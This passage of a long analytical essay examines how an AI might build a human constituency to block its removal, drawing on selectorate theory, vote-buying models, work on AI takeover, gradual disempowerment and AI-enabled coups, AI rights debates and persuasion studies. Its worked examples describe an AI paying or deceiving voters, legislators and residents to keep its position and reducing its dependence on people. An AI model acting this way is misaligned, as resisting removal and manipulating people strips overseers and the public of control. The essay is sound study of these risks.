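- Societal dependence and public support are difficult to reverse. As the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, the immediate costs of restraint become more visible, even if the risks of going on are greater. People may also support AI because it does dangerous work, contributes to medicine or keeps them company. Companies may win support merely by promising such benefits.
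- AI companies' influence is reversible. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, and to use their own systems to persuade the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that set out to discredit its critics.

The difference fits the blocking model. A lobbyist's influence lasts while somebody pays for it, and a new government can refuse to meet him. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do an AI's work cannot get them back just by reversing its decision. Such dependence increases the actual harm that withdrawal would do, while lobbying mostly affects who decides and what they hear. But the two ratings are not fully independent, because Barnett marks each development as making the other worse. If companies use a few years of influence to make society more dependent on AI,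 the dependence may outlast the influence. The ratings are Barnett's judgment rather than measurements.

Barnett's partial remedy is to let people keep using existing systems while governments restrict the training of more powerful ones. That reduces political opposition because people keep the tools they rely on. A government could do something similar with an AI's standing by ending its powers and keeping its services. Albania could drop Diella's title and leave the assistant on e-Albania running, and few users would notice. In the model, people whose payments continue after a withdrawal of recognition have no reason to oppose it.

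This works only if the benefits can continue without the power. A town could keep an AI that explains planning rules after taking away its right to grant permits, but builders who support it because it grants their permits quickly would lose that benefit. Barnett would leave existing systems running only because he assumes they are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If one were, governments would also have to monitor or stop its use, and could not promise its users that nothing would change. He also warns that there may be no clear sign before a point of no return, so people might not learn that they can no longer restrain AI until they try and fail.

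### Where the argument is weakest

Real opponents organise too, which the blocking model leaves out. Olson himself described how large groups do this, for instance when a union offers legal help or insurance only to its members. Such organisations exist before any dispute over an AI begins, so their members don't each have to decide whether to act. In the last case in the table, the 950 unpaid voters would gain 9,500 from withdrawal. If an organisation could collect 1 from each of them, it would have 950 to spend on campaigners, compared with the AI's 2,000.

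Some opponents will also have large stakes. Barnett notes that job losses and the misuse of AI might offset public support for it. A translator who has lost her living to an AI, or a company that has lost a contract because of one, has much more at stake than the average voter. Anila Bisha sued the Albanian government on her own. By Olson's reasoning, small groups with a lot to lose have an advantage on either side, so the AI benefits only if its supporters are more concentrated than its victims, or if it compensates the victims early, as the programs in Critch's story compensate homeowners.

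A rival can also outbid the AI. Under majority rule, the AI held exactly 500 people by paying each of them just over 10. A rival who wants the AI gone, such as a competing company or another AI, needs to win back only one of them, which would cost almost nothing. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder found in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) that someone who buys votes before a rival does may have to buy more than a bare majority to be safe.

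Their reasoning carries over to the illustration. Suppose the AI pays *m* people 10 + *s* each. The rival has to win back *m* − 499 of them, at a cost of *s* each. To be safe from a rival who has 1,000 to spend, the AI must make sure that

(*m* − 499) × *s* ≥ 1,000.

The cheapest way to do this is to pay about 722 people roughly 14.50 each, for a total of about 10,460. A rival with 1,000 to spend has thus more than doubled the AI's bill without spending any of it. The total also exceeds the 10,000 that withdrawal would bring the voters, so removing the AI would leave them worse off overall and, by definition, would no longer count as politically impossible. The same is true if the AI shares its profits equally and pays all 1,000 voters more than 10 each.

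Competition therefore protects people in this model even when the AI stays in place, because the AI has to hand over most of what its removal would have been worth. But this protection depends on a rival being free to make a competing offer. An opposition party can promise to dismiss the AI and continue the payments, though voters may doubt that promise when the AI is already paying them. An AI that controls the budget may also be able to cut off its rivals' funding.

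Finally, people may discover what the AI has been doing, which matters most if it relied on deception. The AI that persuaded people to value withdrawal at 6 saved 2,000, but it holds its 500 supporters with payments of just over 6 each. If a journalist shows them that they would gain 10 from withdrawal, all 500 have a reason to change sides at once, even if they aren't angry about being misled. Secret payments to legislators carry a similar risk, and the people who took them could also go to prison.

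Discovery does not always have this effect. Diella kept its title while the authorities were investigating the agency that built it, though the alleged bid-rigging there was not a scheme to win support for Diella. Exposure also requires someone able to investigate and a public that hears the results, and an AI with influence over the news or the regulator could make either less likely. Exposure does little against benefits that an AI hands out openly. The homeowners in Critch's story may know why they received a second house and still not want to give it back.

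## The case that an AI needing supporters stays answerable to them

If an AI keeps its standing only because certain people defend it, those people have power over it. They can ask for better terms and stop defending it if they don't get them. For example, an AI that paid 500 voters to block its removal would have to keep paying them. On this view, cultivating supporters moves the human check on the AI from the public to those supporters, but does not remove it.

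But supporters can leave only if they have an alternative. The customers of Critch's production web had no other supplier, so their support gave them no leverage over it. La Boétie's tyrant needed favourites to rule, but he could replace any one of them, so he could easily turn on them. The strength of the check therefore depends on how many supporters the AI needs and how easily it can replace each of them. In political science, selectorate theory describes this relationship for human rulers.

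### What supporters can charge

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader spends some of the available revenue, R, on retaining supporters and keeps the rest. In a one-party state, for example, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. If a town council of 40 votes each year on whether an AI may go on granting building permits, S is 40 and W is 21.

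*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, presents a simplified version of the theory. Suppose the AI can keep supporters only by paying them, and a challenger, perhaps a politician or another AI, wants to take over its position.

1. The challenger offers all of R to the W people who will support him once he is in power, which comes to R/W each.
2. He can't commit himself in advance to particular people. Anyone in the selectorate might end up in his coalition, so each has a W/S chance of a place.
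3. A supporter who leaves the AI can therefore expect (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.
4. The AI can promise its present supporters that they will keep their places. It holds them if it pays each of them R/S and a little more, at a total cost of W × R/S.

With R = 1,000 and S = 1,000, a coalition of 10 costs the AI 10, and a coalition of 500 costs it 500.

| Selectorate (S) | Coalition (W) | Payment to each supporter | Total cost | What the AI keeps |
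|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 950 |

An AI could weaken its supporters by enlarging the pool of people who could replace them, without removing anyone. If it has ten supporters and a challenger would choose his own ten from only 20 people, each current supporter has an even chance of a place under him, which puts them in a strong position. If the pool grows to 1,000, that chance falls to one in 100 and their position becomes weak.

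Diella is near the opposite extreme. Its title depends on one person, the prime minister, and while he holds office a challenger could seek support only from him. W and S are both 1, so the formula gives a cost of R, which is all the revenue Diella would have if it had any of its own. Diella would then be completely answerable to the prime minister and to nobody else.

The simplified case leaves out something that helps supporters. A challenger needs some of the AI's supporters on the day he takes over, so he can pay those people at once and for certain. Only his later payments are in doubt. Suppose that payments come every year, and that people value a payment next year at a fraction δ of the same payment now. If the AI pays each supporter *g* a year, staying is worth *g*/(1 − δ). Leaving is worth R/W now, plus a W/S chance of receiving *g* in every later year, assuming that the challenger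 ends up paying what the AI paid. The two are equal when the AI's yearly cost is

W*g* = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S).

If δ is 0.9, a coalition of 10 out of 1,000 costs about 101 and a coalition of 500 costs about 182. The larger coalition costs less than twice as much, compared with 50 times as much in the simplified case. The AI keeps more than 800 of its 1,000 either way. Patience weakens the supporters' position here, because people who expect the AI to pay them for many years are hard to tempt with one large payment from somebody else.

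### Supporters of a long-serving leader

Supporters may also lose bargaining power over time. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, extend selectorate theory to cover a leader's years in office. A new leader takes support from whoever offers it, gradually learns which supporters she trusts, and replaces the others. Two of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet were out by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. Early supporters know they may be replaced, so they want large rewards right away. Those who survive the reshuffles expect to stay, which gives them a reason to accept less and to help put down revolts.

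Melnick and colleagues tested this on data from many countries. The longer leaders stayed in power, the less they provided in total and the larger the share they gave their supporters as private benefits. The effect was small compared with that of coalition size.

Nobody has tested this on an AI, and there are reasons to expect either result. Supporters can see a human leader's illness or death coming, but an AI has no natural end of tenure, so its supporters might expect payments to continue indefinitely and settle for very little. An AI that handles its supporters' correspondence might also learn sooner than a human leader would which of them it can rely on. But companies often replace their models, and supporters who thought a new version might choose different people would be back in the position of Castro's first cabinet. Melnick and colleagues suggest that their result gives democracies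 a reason for term limits. An expiry date on an AI's authority would have a similar effect, provided that renewal required a real choice.

### People outside the coalition

An AI that is answerable to its supporters may still do little for anyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish private goods, which a leader can give to chosen people, from public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which she can either split among the supporters she needs or spend on a public good worth $20 to every person. Ten supporters would prefer the split, which gives them $100 each, but 100 supporters would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. In a town of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth $20,000 in total, but a leader who needs only 10 supporters does best by giving them the $1,000.

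Real policies usually mix the two. The political scientist Robert Bates described African governments that bought all of their farmers' crops through official boards, generally below the world price, and then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the governments preferred subsidies because they could decide who got them. An AI that issued building permits could do the same by making the ordinary procedure slow and offering its supporters a quick one.

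Governments with larger coalitions provide more public goods, according to the studies Melnick and colleagues cite. Most of those governments are democracies, so some of the difference may come from courts, newspapers and other things democracies have. An AI with a large coalition but no free press around it might serve the public less well than these studies suggest.

To see what outsiders stand to lose, it helps to separate different ways of losing power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

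- Domination means that an AI has illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they would not otherwise do.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power and have no concern for human flourishing, but the distinctions also apply to an AI that gathers supporters. It would most easily dominate people who aren't among those supporters. Bales notes that power over someone isn't always domination. A basketball coach, for example, decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. On one view he discusses, power must be used for the sake of the people under it to avoid being domination.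 If an AI needs only 10 supporters out of 1,000 people, that need gives it no reason to act for the sake of the other 990, even if some of its decisions happen to help them.

Incapacitation is less likely to follow, because the 990 could live comfortably under an AI that ignored them. Bales thinks the danger grows if an AI has goals with no natural limit, since it might then take resources that people need.

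Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss suffered by humanity as a species, and by his definition even a dictator's whims count as human influence. An AI that took direction from 10 of 1,000 people would therefore not have disenfranchised humanity, although the other 990 would have no say. In this sense, an AI that cultivates supporters does leave a human check in place, but the 990 would gain nothing from it.

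Bales adds in a note that an AI could shape people's beliefs and preferences to fit its own interests, and so influence civilisation. He thinks this raises issues similar to disenfranchisement, though he does not call it that. Shaping beliefs would also weaken the supporters' hold over the AI, much as persuasion lowered the price of blocking a vote. In the simplified case, if 500 supporters believed that a challenger would have only half as much to hand out, the AI could keep them for 250 instead of 500, even though they would be as free to leave as before.

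### If the AI stops needing people

So far W has been at least 1. The most serious objection to the claim that an AI would stay answerable to its human supporters is that it might eventually stop needing them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them to do the work that brings in taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Governments have therefore had reasons besides elections to educate people and give them political rights. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to serve their citizens, since they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without needing much from everyone else. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position. Citizens might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

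No AI has to plan this. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand work to AI because it is cheaper and faster and because rival states are doing the same. They also doubt that sharing the proceeds would solve the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their work. This reverses the relationship in selectorate theory, where supporters have power over leaders because they can withhold their support. People would still receive money, but they would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped.

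A ruler's source of revenue may also affect how they respond to unrest. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider leaders who face a possible revolution. These leaders can restrict freedom of assembly and information, which makes it harder for people to organise, or they can appease people with more public goods, and their choice depends partly on where their revenue comes from. A government that lives on its citizens' work risks damaging the economy if it stops them from meeting and sharing information. An AI whose revenue came from automated firms would risk less by restricting these freedoms.

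Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, extends the argument to the use of force. In most of its scenarios, a human such as a president or the head of an AI company seizes power. AI systems loyal to that person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even dictators now rely, and after the coup the new ruler could also replace the people who helped carry it out. In selectorate terms, W (the size of the winning coalition) falls towards zero once the supporters have helped the ruler take power.

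An AI acting for itself could follow the same course, but Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the scenario depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. This included AI that could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot then cost $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. It added that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

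A ruling AI that replaced people with AI systems might also still depend on others. If several companies supplied those systems, it would need the cooperation of the systems or the companies that controlled them. Forethought recommends this kind of arrangement for armies, with several independent providers supplying the AI and no single person commanding enough of it to stage a coup. This would keep W above 1 even in an automated army.

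### How long the dependence could last

If an AI will one day no longer need people, cultivating their support may matter only for a transitional period. Bales describes such a period, in which an AI is strong enough to take power over people but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. In his account, an AI has a reason to seek that power only within this range of abilities, which he calls a "Goldilocks zone". An AI might pass through the zone and then leave people alone, particularly if its goals were modest. Or the zone might not exist, because any AI strong enough to control people would already have no use for them.

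Bales was thinking mainly of control by force, and he doubts that force would be an AI's best method even inside the zone. People would retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so trade might be safer. Cultivation is closer to trade and can begin much earlier, because an AI can give a council reasons to renew its authority without being able to overpower anyone.

The dependence would probably also end at different times for different kinds of work. Software can replace a clerk who assesses taxes sooner than it can replace a technician who repairs power lines. A legislator's vote counts by law, so an AI could write every bill that a parliament considers and still need the members to pass them. It could ignore their votes only if officials, police or machines kept carrying out its decisions after parliament had ended its authority. By then it would hold power by force, and people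 could no longer restrain it by withdrawing recognition.

Cultivating supporters could help an AI reach the point where it no longer needs them. Its supporters might be the people who decide whether to let it take over the tax office, and later the police. Each step could benefit them while reducing the number of people the AI needs afterwards.

The supporters would have good reason to refuse if they expected the AI to stop needing them. In the version of the model with yearly payments, the AI kept 10 supporters for about 101 in total because they expected to be paid for years. If they expected it to drop them next year, they would care only about what they received now. The challenger could pay them 100 each at once, so the AI would have to spend its whole revenue of 1,000 to match that offer, and more if they also hoped for later payments from the challenger. If supporters expect an AI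 to outgrow them, defending it is therefore very expensive, and it might not be able to afford enough of them.

That protection fails if the supporters don't expect to be dropped, if each of them expects to be among the last to go, or if they have no challenger to turn to. Competition is another reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions that keep people in their jobs may lose out to rivals that automate. Officials could then see exactly what they were giving up and still approve automation, as the boards in Critch's story did.

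So cultivating human support probably matters most during a transition, but the transition could last for decades, and nobody knows how to work out when it will end. Its length depends partly on policy. For instance, a government could require several human officials to approve an AI's larger payments, and make sure those officials did not owe their jobs to the AI. The approvals would take time and money, and a government in close competition with another state would be under pressure to drop them.

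## The case that human support for an AI can be deserved

People often organise to defend institutions, and may have good reasons to. When patients march to keep a hospital open, few people would conclude that the hospital has captured them. If an AI ran a town's planning office well, residents who campaigned to keep it might also be taking part in ordinary politics. On this view, a large constituency can be a sign that an AI deserves its standing, and opponents who fail to remove it may have failed because they didn't persuade enough people.

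The most familiar reason an AI can deserve human support is that it serves people well. Two other reasons are specific to AI. Some systems may have interests that count morally, and giving AI legal rights may make violent conflict with it less likely.

### Interests that may count morally

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that some AI systems may be moral patients by about 2035. A moral patient is a being that matters for its own sake, as most people think a dog does and a car does not. They describe two routes:

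- Consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, certain computations are enough for consciousness, and some near-future AI will perform them.
- Robust agency is enough, certain kinds of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency, and some near-future AI will have them.

Long and colleagues claim only a realistic possibility that each route holds. They worry that people could treat AIs that are moral patients as objects and harm them on a huge scale, as people have harmed farmed animals. They also worry that people could needlessly sacrifice human or animal interests for AIs that are not moral patients. For both reasons, they ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies.

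Kyle Fish, a co-author who joined Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in August 2025 that people don't understand human consciousness or AI systems well enough to compare them directly. Some critics think this makes AI welfare tests pointless, but Fish thinks it is a reason to start developing them now.

Even if an AI has interests, they are only a reason not to harm it, and perhaps not to delete it. They are not a reason to let it keep issuing building permits, just as a child's interests count fully but don't make her fit to be a judge. Concern for an AI's welfare therefore bears mainly on retirement, and even then a company could retire a model and keep a copy. It gives little reason to oppose repeal or dismissal, unless losing the position would itself harm the AI.

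### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start with a game between people and capable AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. They set aside whether an AI can feel anything.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

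People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A law against deleting or reprogramming the AI would be an unreliable solution to this. Suppose people can still make the AI work for them, but under the law it gets 1,500 if it obeys and people get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it would get by fighting and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI also has reason to doubt that the law will last, because everything it gains from the law is a loss to people.

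Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Trade between humans and AIs would then benefit both sides, and the benefits would accumulate with each round. In their worked example, a side that attacks alone gets 10 and two sides that attack each other get 2 each, but three rounds of honest trade give each side 12. Peace still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. If the only options are to attack or trade, these payoffs mean that each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too.

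The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI becomes better than them at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason. But people need energy too, so an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve.

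If Salib and Goldstein are right, people have a selfish reason to defend an AI's contracts and property, but that reason doesn't extend to everything the AI might do to protect them. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights, and note that foreign companies can have secure contracts without a vote. They also suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to invest in political influence. Under such a law, an AI that paid legislators to protect its contracts would break a condition of having them.

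They consider the worry that early rights could create a point of no return, after which people could no longer agree to remove AI systems. They reply that people would probably want to remove the systems only after something very frightening, such as a failed takeover, and would then unite. This reply is less convincing for a slow decline, in which no single event alarms everyone. Under the proposal, trading rights are also supposed to keep the peace because people would lose a lot by ending them, but that same loss would make the rights hard to withdraw if granting them turned out to be a mistake.

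Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for today's leading AI systems on moral and legal grounds. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these systems did have would be of the wrong kind for personhood, partly because they increasingly work in swarms. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, someone would also have to decide whether the rights belong to the model or to each copy. An AI with one vote per copy could gain votes by copying itself.

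### Who campaigns for AI rights

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) is a Houston nonprofit that campaigns on moral grounds. Crouse (2025) reported in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* that the businessman Michael Samadi started it in December 2024 after conversations with a ChatGPT chatbot he called Maya. According to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*, the group claims to have three human and seven AI members and to have formed at the AIs' request. It does not claim that all AI systems are conscious. In replies to the Guardian that Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?* reprinted, the chatbot said that the group keeps watch in case one of them is, and that a key goal is to protect AIs from deletion and "forced obedience".

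UFAIR is a constituency in that its members want to defend AI systems, but it has few means of doing so. UFAIR (2025) claimed to be working in more than 15 countries, but a petition in Maya's voice, *Stop the Silent Erasure of Digital Beings*, appears to have attracted only 183 signatures.

The opposing side has more prominent support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects AI personhood and calls for people to be able to shut down powerful systems immediately. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Richard Branson and Susan Rice, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

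Most Americans also reject rights for AI, at least when pollsters ask about AI in general. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reported a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people, in which 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21 percent said so.

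A 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, found more support with a different question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports that 38 percent of American adults in the survey supported legal rights for sentient AI. The later figure of 11 percent does not show that support fell, because the earlier question asked people to assume that the AI was sentient, which many of them doubt. In the same survey, 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, so at least some people must support both the ban and legal rights for any sentient AI that exists.

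If support for AI rights depends on whether people think AI is sentient, an AI could gain supporters by convincing them that it is. Whether it would then deserve their support depends partly on what moral status is.

### Whether a declaration can create moral status

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed in *How to Do Robots with Words* (2023) that people help create moral status by talking about it. On this view, saying "robots have moral status" helps make it true, somewhat as an official's words at a wedding make two people married. In the strongest version, moral status is only what a community has established through speech and other practices.

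This would make moral status much like Searle's status functions, but the comparison has problems. A wedding official has authority under rules that people already accept, but nobody has the authority to decide what others owe a robot just by announcing it. People who claim that robots have moral status also have to give reasons. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) changed many people's views of animals because he argued that animals can suffer, and his readers could check whether that was true. If he had merely declared that animals have moral status, communities that disagreed about it would have had nothing to discuss.

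A defender could answer that such a declaration is only a proposal, which succeeds if enough people accept it. That may describe how social rules change, but it has the strange implication that an AI that deceived everyone into calling it a moral patient would become one, and nobody could say that they had been mistaken.

It is more plausible that law and morality differ here. A parliament can make an AI a legal person by passing a law, as it can for a company, but it cannot give the AI the ability to suffer.

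In *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, Stein (2024) argues that people should not treat machines as persons. He thinks a speaker counts as saying something only if others can hold the speaker responsible for it. A shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and goes on selling owes her customers an explanation. A calculator takes on no obligation by displaying 4, and Stein thinks the same is true of a chatbot, however fluent.

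Computationalists object that human brains also work by cause and effect, so causation alone cannot show that a machine is unable to take on obligations. Stein answers that responsibility arises from growing up among people who can approve of you or exclude you. This is a serious reply, but it leaves open whether a future machine could belong to such a community.

Stein's warning about the consequences doesn't depend on settling that dispute. He expects people to grant machines more of the statuses of persons as the imitation improves, because companies design chatbots to seem like someone. Children might come to prefer an AI tutor or nanny to any human, and a generation raised by machines might never learn to hold others responsible or take part in shared decisions. He proposes a minimum age of 18 for the most humanlike systems. If he is right about how companies design chatbots, a company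 could get people to accept an AI as a person even if the AI had no plan to win anyone over.

### How to tell earned from manufactured acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams held in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state must be able to offer a justification to the people it coerces. Under his critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. A government therefore cannot meet the requirement by teaching everyone that its rule is right.

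Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced" by a power. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

The social theorist Steven Lukes focused more on how power works than on what justifies it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open dispute, such as a vote. The second is keeping an issue off the agenda, so no vote takes place. The third is shaping what people want or believe, so they never have a complaint to raise.

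The third dimension is hard to demonstrate because people who seem content may really be so. To show that power has shaped their wants against their interests, a critic needs some idea of what they would want otherwise. Lukes suggested looking at what people would choose if they were free of that power. A town could try something similar by suspending its planning AI for a few months, or by comparing itself with a neighbour that never had one.

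### An AI that serves, pays or deceives

The town council in the earlier example votes each year on whether its AI may keep granting building permits. Suppose also that courts enforce the AI's decisions.

If the AI serves residents well, it might issue permits in six days instead of six weeks, with few errors. Its power helped to produce their support, since it needed that power to issue permits. But if that were enough to disqualify their support, no competent official could earn any. Residents who ask why they support the AI will find that permits are quick, which gives them no reason to change their minds. They also wanted quick permits before the AI arrived, so the AI did not create that desire. Their support becomes harder to assess if the AI chooses which statistics to publish, or if the town has dismissed its planners and people can no longer picture an alternative.

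Now suppose the AI pays 50 builders out of the permit fees, and they campaign to keep it. The builders know why they support it, so understanding how they came to do so would not change their minds. The AI did not shape their desire for money either. In Lukes's terms, it is using the first dimension of power to win the vote. But it bought their support with money that its position let it control, so by Williams's principle that support does not justify the position. Residents who got nothing also have no reason to accept the position. A rebate that the council openly voted to give every resident would be closer to ordinary budget politics, as long as the AI had not arranged it to secure its own renewal.

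Support is most clearly undeserved when the AI wins it by deception. For example, the AI might use its official reports to convince residents that permits would take two years without it, when they would really take six weeks. The AI's own power would have produced that belief, and residents would give it up if they knew how they had acquired it. This is also a case of Lukes's third dimension of power, because people who believe the reports never start to want an alternative. If the AI's manufacturer had spread the same falsehood in advertisements, a narrow reading of Williams's principle might not cover it, because the AI's power would not have produced the belief. The belief would still fail his test, because residents would give it up if they understood where it came from.

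UFAIR does not fit neatly into any of these cases. Samadi took up the cause after talking to a chatbot that stood to benefit from it, but the chatbot had no coercive power over him, so Williams's principle barely applies. One can still ask whether he would keep his view if he fully understood how training shapes a chatbot's replies. He might, since Long and colleagues know a great deal about such systems and still take AI welfare seriously. The suspicious origin of his view is a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

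These tests concern whether acceptance justifies an AI's power. Acceptance can sustain that power even when it fails the tests. The vote of a council member whom the AI has deceived counts as much as the vote of one who has studied the permit records, and clerks process the AI's decisions and courts enforce them whatever the members' reasons for accepting it. Courts can set aside a contract obtained by fraud, but they rarely undo a vote because the voters believed something false.

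## How far AI systems can change what people believe

If even deceived supporters can keep an AI in place, the argument that it could manufacture recognition depends partly on how many people it could persuade by argument, honest or not, and for how long. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but their studies covered policies, elections and misinformation, not the standing of an AI.

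In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI by text for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat with an AI about something nonpolitical or have no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

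### How far one conversation moves people

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a persuading AI moved towards its side by 9.4 points on average. In the conditions the researchers predicted would work best, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

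*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could persuade as well as AI by having both argue for the same ten British policies. The humans included ordinary survey participants, people who had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters and 19 canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All but the ordinary participants competed for a top prize of £1,000. Nobody told the people reading the arguments whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

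| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

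AI systems had smaller effects in a presidential race. Before the 2024 US election, researchers randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot. The same researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Massachusetts, the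 effect on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs was above 10 points.

These differences probably arose because most Americans already had firm views of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. At first, people's views on an AI's right to issue building permits would be more like their views on the psychedelics ballot measure. If political parties took sides on the issue, people would probably become harder to persuade.

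### Why the AI persuades

The AI's main advantage seems to be the number of specific claims it can make. In the contest with experts, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their persuasiveness.

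The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation, and the limit on the AI changed both the length and the speed of its replies. The researchers also can't tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

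The 2025 study supports the same conclusion. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to draw out the person's own views first, or to appeal to their moral values, was less effective than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant advantage for tailored messages written by GPT-4.

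Researchers disagree more about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive clearly beat a generic message. But in the much larger 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

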